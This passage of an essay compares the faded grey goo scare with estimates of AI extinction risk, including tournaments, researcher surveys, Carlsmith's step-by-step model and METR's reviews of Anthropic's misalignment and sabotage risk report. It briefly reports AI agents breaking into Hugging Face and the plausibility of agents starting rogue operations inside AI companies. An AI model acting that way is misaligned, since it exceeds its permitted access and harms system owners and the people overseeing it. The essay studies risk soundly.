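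Both nanotechnology rows cover more than grey goo. The accident row includes escaped replicators along with every other kind of accident, so the figure for accidental grey goo should be below 0.5 per cent. The weapons row includes replicators released on purpose, but also ordinary arms that a nanofactory produced in bulk. Phoenix and Treder (2008), in *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, trace the new dangers of molecular manufacturing mainly to its availability and misuse. In 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation, which funds research on such risks, had a similar worry about large arsenals, according to *Artificial intelligence and nanotechnology 'threaten civilisation'*. Much of the 5 per cent therefore probably concerns weapons that do not copy themselves.

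Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, although some people may have left a blank to mean zero, which would make the medians too high. People who attend a conference on catastrophes are also likely to be more worried than most.

### Newer estimates for AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a four-month tournament on threats to humanity. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its 169 forecasters included subject experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate predictions. The organisers encouraged them to forecast accurately and to persuade each other. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the two groups were supposed to converge on good estimates but did not. In the results, published in 2023, the experts' median estimate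 of the chance of extinction by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'.

The institute tried again that spring with eleven people who doubted the danger and eleven who feared it. After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' had hardly moved from 0.1 per cent. Much of the disagreement was about how soon things might go wrong. For a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median was 30 per cent and the worried group's was 40.

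In autumn 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, using several versions of a question about how likely AI was to lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. Among the 1,321 who answered the broadest version, the median estimate was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the version, put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

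The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains the newest large set of forecasts, which a panel gave in May and June. The institute asked the panel about two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

In September 2026 individual researchers' guesses became front-page news. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about superintelligence, and a colleague, Evan Hubinger, responded with an estimate of the risk. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger sees a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within ten years without proper safeguards, but considers the current risk low. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance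 AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives the figure as "more than" 10 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that an online panic followed as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss such odds.

| When | Who | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2100 | 0.38% |
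| 2022 | Tournament experts | Same | 2100 | 3% |
| 2022 | Tournament superforecasters | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2.1% |
| 2022 | Tournament experts | Same | 2100 | 12% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| 2026 | Expert panel, slow progress | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% |
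| 2026 | Expert panel, rapid progress | Same | 2100 | 10% |
| 2026 | Evan Hubinger | AI kills everyone | Within 10 years | 10% or more |

All the figures except Hubinger's are medians. Some other individuals give much higher estimates. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as putting the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, with no date. Klainerman also cites a news report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a figure of 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Axios lists Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99 per cent, while Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

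### The missing robots

None of these surveys includes a question about a robot uprising. The Global Challenges Foundation's 2015 list of twelve risks included nanotechnology and AI but had no separate entry for robots.

The likely reason is that specialists regard robots as equipment that somebody or something else would use. If a rogue AI directed an army of robots, forecasters would count the deaths under AI. In the 2026 panel's rapid scenario, machines do physical work as well as the best humans.

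The same panel also considered smaller disasters, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of one by 2050 at 62 per cent, the median superforecaster at 70, and the general public at 35. Forecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, then from autonomous or AI-assisted military systems, and less often from transport accidents. The last two causes involve robots of a sort, but as weapons and vehicles rather than in an uprising.

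The lack of a separate estimate for a robot uprising suggests that few specialists think robots would start one by themselves, though it does not show that an uprising is improbable.

### Why the numbers differ

Some of the disagreement arises only because the estimates define catastrophe differently. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that people use "doom" for existential catastrophe, for extinction and for permanent disempowerment. An AI takeover that killed nobody would count in the AI Impacts question but not in the tournament's. If a terrorist used AI to design a plague that killed a billion people, the 2026 panel could count it as an AI-related catastrophe, even without an AI takeover.

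The periods differ too. If a disaster has probability *P* over *n* years, and the risk is the same every year, then the yearly risk is

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent in ten years is about 1 per cent a year. The Oxford participants' estimate of 5 per cent for AI covered 92 years, which is about 0.06 per cent a year. His annual figure is nearly twenty times theirs, although his total is only twice as high.

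Small changes in wording also affect the estimates. In the AI Impacts survey, one group gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment in any way. Another group gave 10 per cent for the chance that this would happen because humans could not control the AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Specifying a cause apparently made the disaster seem more plausible.

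The choice of average can also change the reported figure. If eight people out of ten say 5 per cent and the other two say 60, the median is 5 per cent and the mean is 16, close to the AI Impacts result. A headline that gives the mean therefore partly reflects the highest estimates.

Survey estimates may depend most on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of people who attended an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their mean answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was 50.5 per cent. The audience had chosen to attend, and the question's wording had changed slightly. Even the AI Impacts survey reflects only the minority of researchers who replied.

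One person can also give very different estimates. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton putting the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years at 10 per cent, and elsewhere putting the existential threat at more than 50 per cent. Hinton explained that the higher number is his own impression and the lower one allows for colleagues who disagree. He also told CNN that anybody who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

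### No track record

As long as humanity survives, nobody can tell whether a forecast of 0.4 per cent was better than one of 20 per cent. Forecasts of AI's progress are easier to check, and several prominent ones have underestimated its speed. The tournament's superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and its experts in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

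*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports earlier forecasts by the panel behind the 2026 forecasts. The vast majority also predicted much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies, who warned of imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

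Forecasters who underestimate AI's speed do not necessarily underestimate its danger. But the 2026 panel thought a catastrophe was about five times as likely with rapid progress as with slow progress, so a mistake about speed would affect its estimate of the risk.

### Multiplying guesses

Some researchers break the disaster into steps instead of guessing the total. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six:

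1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI agents that can plan and are highly capable (65 per cent).
2. People have strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
3. Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive (40 per cent).
4. Some of the dangerous ones seek power on a large scale (65 per cent).
5. They go on to disempower humanity (40 per cent).
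6. That amounts to an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

Each probability assumes that the steps before it have happened, so the total is their product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Nobody can judge steps like these to within ten percentage points. Raising each figure by ten points, with the last capped at 100, brings the combined probability to nearly 13 per cent, while lowering each by ten points brings it to under 2 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

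Splitting a scenario into more steps also tends to lower the estimate, because people rarely put any step at 99 per cent, even when it nearly follows from the one before. A list with only one route also leaves out every other way the disaster could happen. These problems would affect an estimate for grey goo just as badly, since someone would have to guess the odds of building an assembler, making it forage and releasing it.

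### Today's models

Experts can say more about models that already exist, because they can test them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk that the company's own models are misaligned and cause a catastrophe. Its argument links eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Many of the claims use phrases like "unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" rather than numbers, so readers can't multiply them to get an overall probability. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that the company rated this risk low, up from very low in February.

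Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its attempts to train the models to behave well. They considered the company's evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not sure its methods would have revealed a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

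In March, METR (2026) had similarly judged the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, to be very low but not negligible. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that agents inside AI companies had the ability and motive to start a very small rogue operation. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the following month.

A third review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), appeared in November and drew on much more of Anthropic's private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. It also thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

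These judgements are compatible with Hubinger's 10 per cent, which covers future models. If today's models are safe chiefly because they are not capable enough, each more capable model needs a new assessment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the methods for this are not ready. She considers "nascent" a generous description of the science of loss of control, and finds it hard to set a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead.

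### The grey goo scare

Grey goo did cause a scare twenty years ago, but people who doubt that AI is dangerous sometimes exaggerate the scare when they argue that grey goo frightened everyone and came to nothing.

Public fear of grey goo began with Joy's essay in 2000 and grew with Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* in late 2002. In the novel, tiny robots escape from a laboratory in the Nevada desert, evolve and learn to hunt people. Crichton's introduction presented the danger as real. The physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out in a review that machines so small could not chase anyone, because air would be as thick as treacle to them and they could hardly move through it. His objection would not apply to a replicator that drifted on the wind.

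In April 2003 British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo. He had taken an interest in a critical report on nanotechnology by the ETC Group, a Canadian campaign organisation that wanted a moratorium on some of the research. The following year he wrote that he had never used the expression and did not believe tiny robots would devour the planet. He was concerned about more ordinary harms and who would control the technology.

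By then the British government had asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate nanotechnology. Their report of July 2004 found no sign that anyone could build self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future. It recommended more attention to nanoparticles, very fine particles that were already going into products and might be toxic. Newspaper stories about grey goo had alarmed readers for a while, but they had not turned the public against nanotechnology. A survey for the report found that only 29 per cent of British adults had heard of it. Among those who could say what it was, 68 per cent expected it to improve life and 4 per cent expected it to make life worse.

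That June, Drexler, who had made the phrase "grey goo" famous, told *Nature* that he wished he had never used it. He and Phoenix had just published their argument that factories need not contain free-roaming replicators.

### Why the fear faded

Their argument refuted one version of the scenario, in which ordinary nanotechnology turns into grey goo by accident. It did not rule out grey goo made deliberately, and nobody has since shown that to be physically impossible.

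The technology also stalled. A study of molecular manufacturing ordered by the US Congress came out in 2006. Its committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient such systems might become, and suggested experiments to find out. Nobody has built an assembler in the twenty years since, so the fear of grey goo has faded, even though assemblers may still be possible.

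Attention also moved away from replicators. Governments and companies spent their nanotechnology money on coatings, electronics and medicines, and the word "nanotechnology" came to mean those things. The main list of threats in the 2022 tournament covered diseases, nuclear weapons, AI and natural disasters, but did not list nanotechnology separately. Some people who had worried about replicators, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, concentrated on AI. Part of the fear returned in 2024, when biologists warned about mirror bacteria.

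The stall in assembler development probably matters most. If somebody had built a working assembler in 2010, governments would still have worried about who might misuse it, even with Drexler and Phoenix's paper.

### Would fears about AI fade the same way?

AI resembles grey goo in several ways. In both cases, people predicted the worst outcome by reasoning about a machine that does not exist, and no experiment has shown that it would happen. Some of the people who raised the alarm were also the technology's greatest enthusiasts. The most popular version of the danger, a killer swarm or a hateful computer, is not the one specialists fear most. Some forecasts also assume that remarkably fast growth will continue, which it may not.

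The differences are larger:

| | Grey goo in 2004 | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exists | No assembler of any kind | Agents in wide use that plan, write software and break into computers |
| Incidents | None | Several, including the Hugging Face break-in |
| Demand for the dangerous abilities | Almost none | Customers pay for them |
| Investment | Little for assemblers | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year |
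| Progress | Slower than Joy expected | Faster than many forecasters expected |

On 30 September 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), given by METR's president, covered the Hugging Face break-in and patterns across the industry. The Royal Society had no incidents to examine when it considered grey goo in 2004.

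Grey goo stopped being a worry because engineers had no use for its most dangerous feature and could not build the rest. Fears of an AI takeover might fade for the same reasons if AI progress stopped well short of superintelligence, or if developers found a way to sell capable agents without the dangerous abilities, but neither has happened yet.

The argument might still work as a general warning against scares. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a rough idea of how much weight it can bear. If *n* alarms of a similar kind have all proved false, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one is real is

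1 / (n + 2)

After one false alarm about grey goo, the rule puts the chance that the next alarm is true at a third. That is far too high to take literally, because the rule starts from complete ignorance and treats all alarms as alike, which is the point the two sides dispute. The record is also biased, since nobody would be left to record a true alarm about extinction. Even so, ten false alarms would lower the chance only to 8 per cent, and it would take eighteen to reach the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in 2023.
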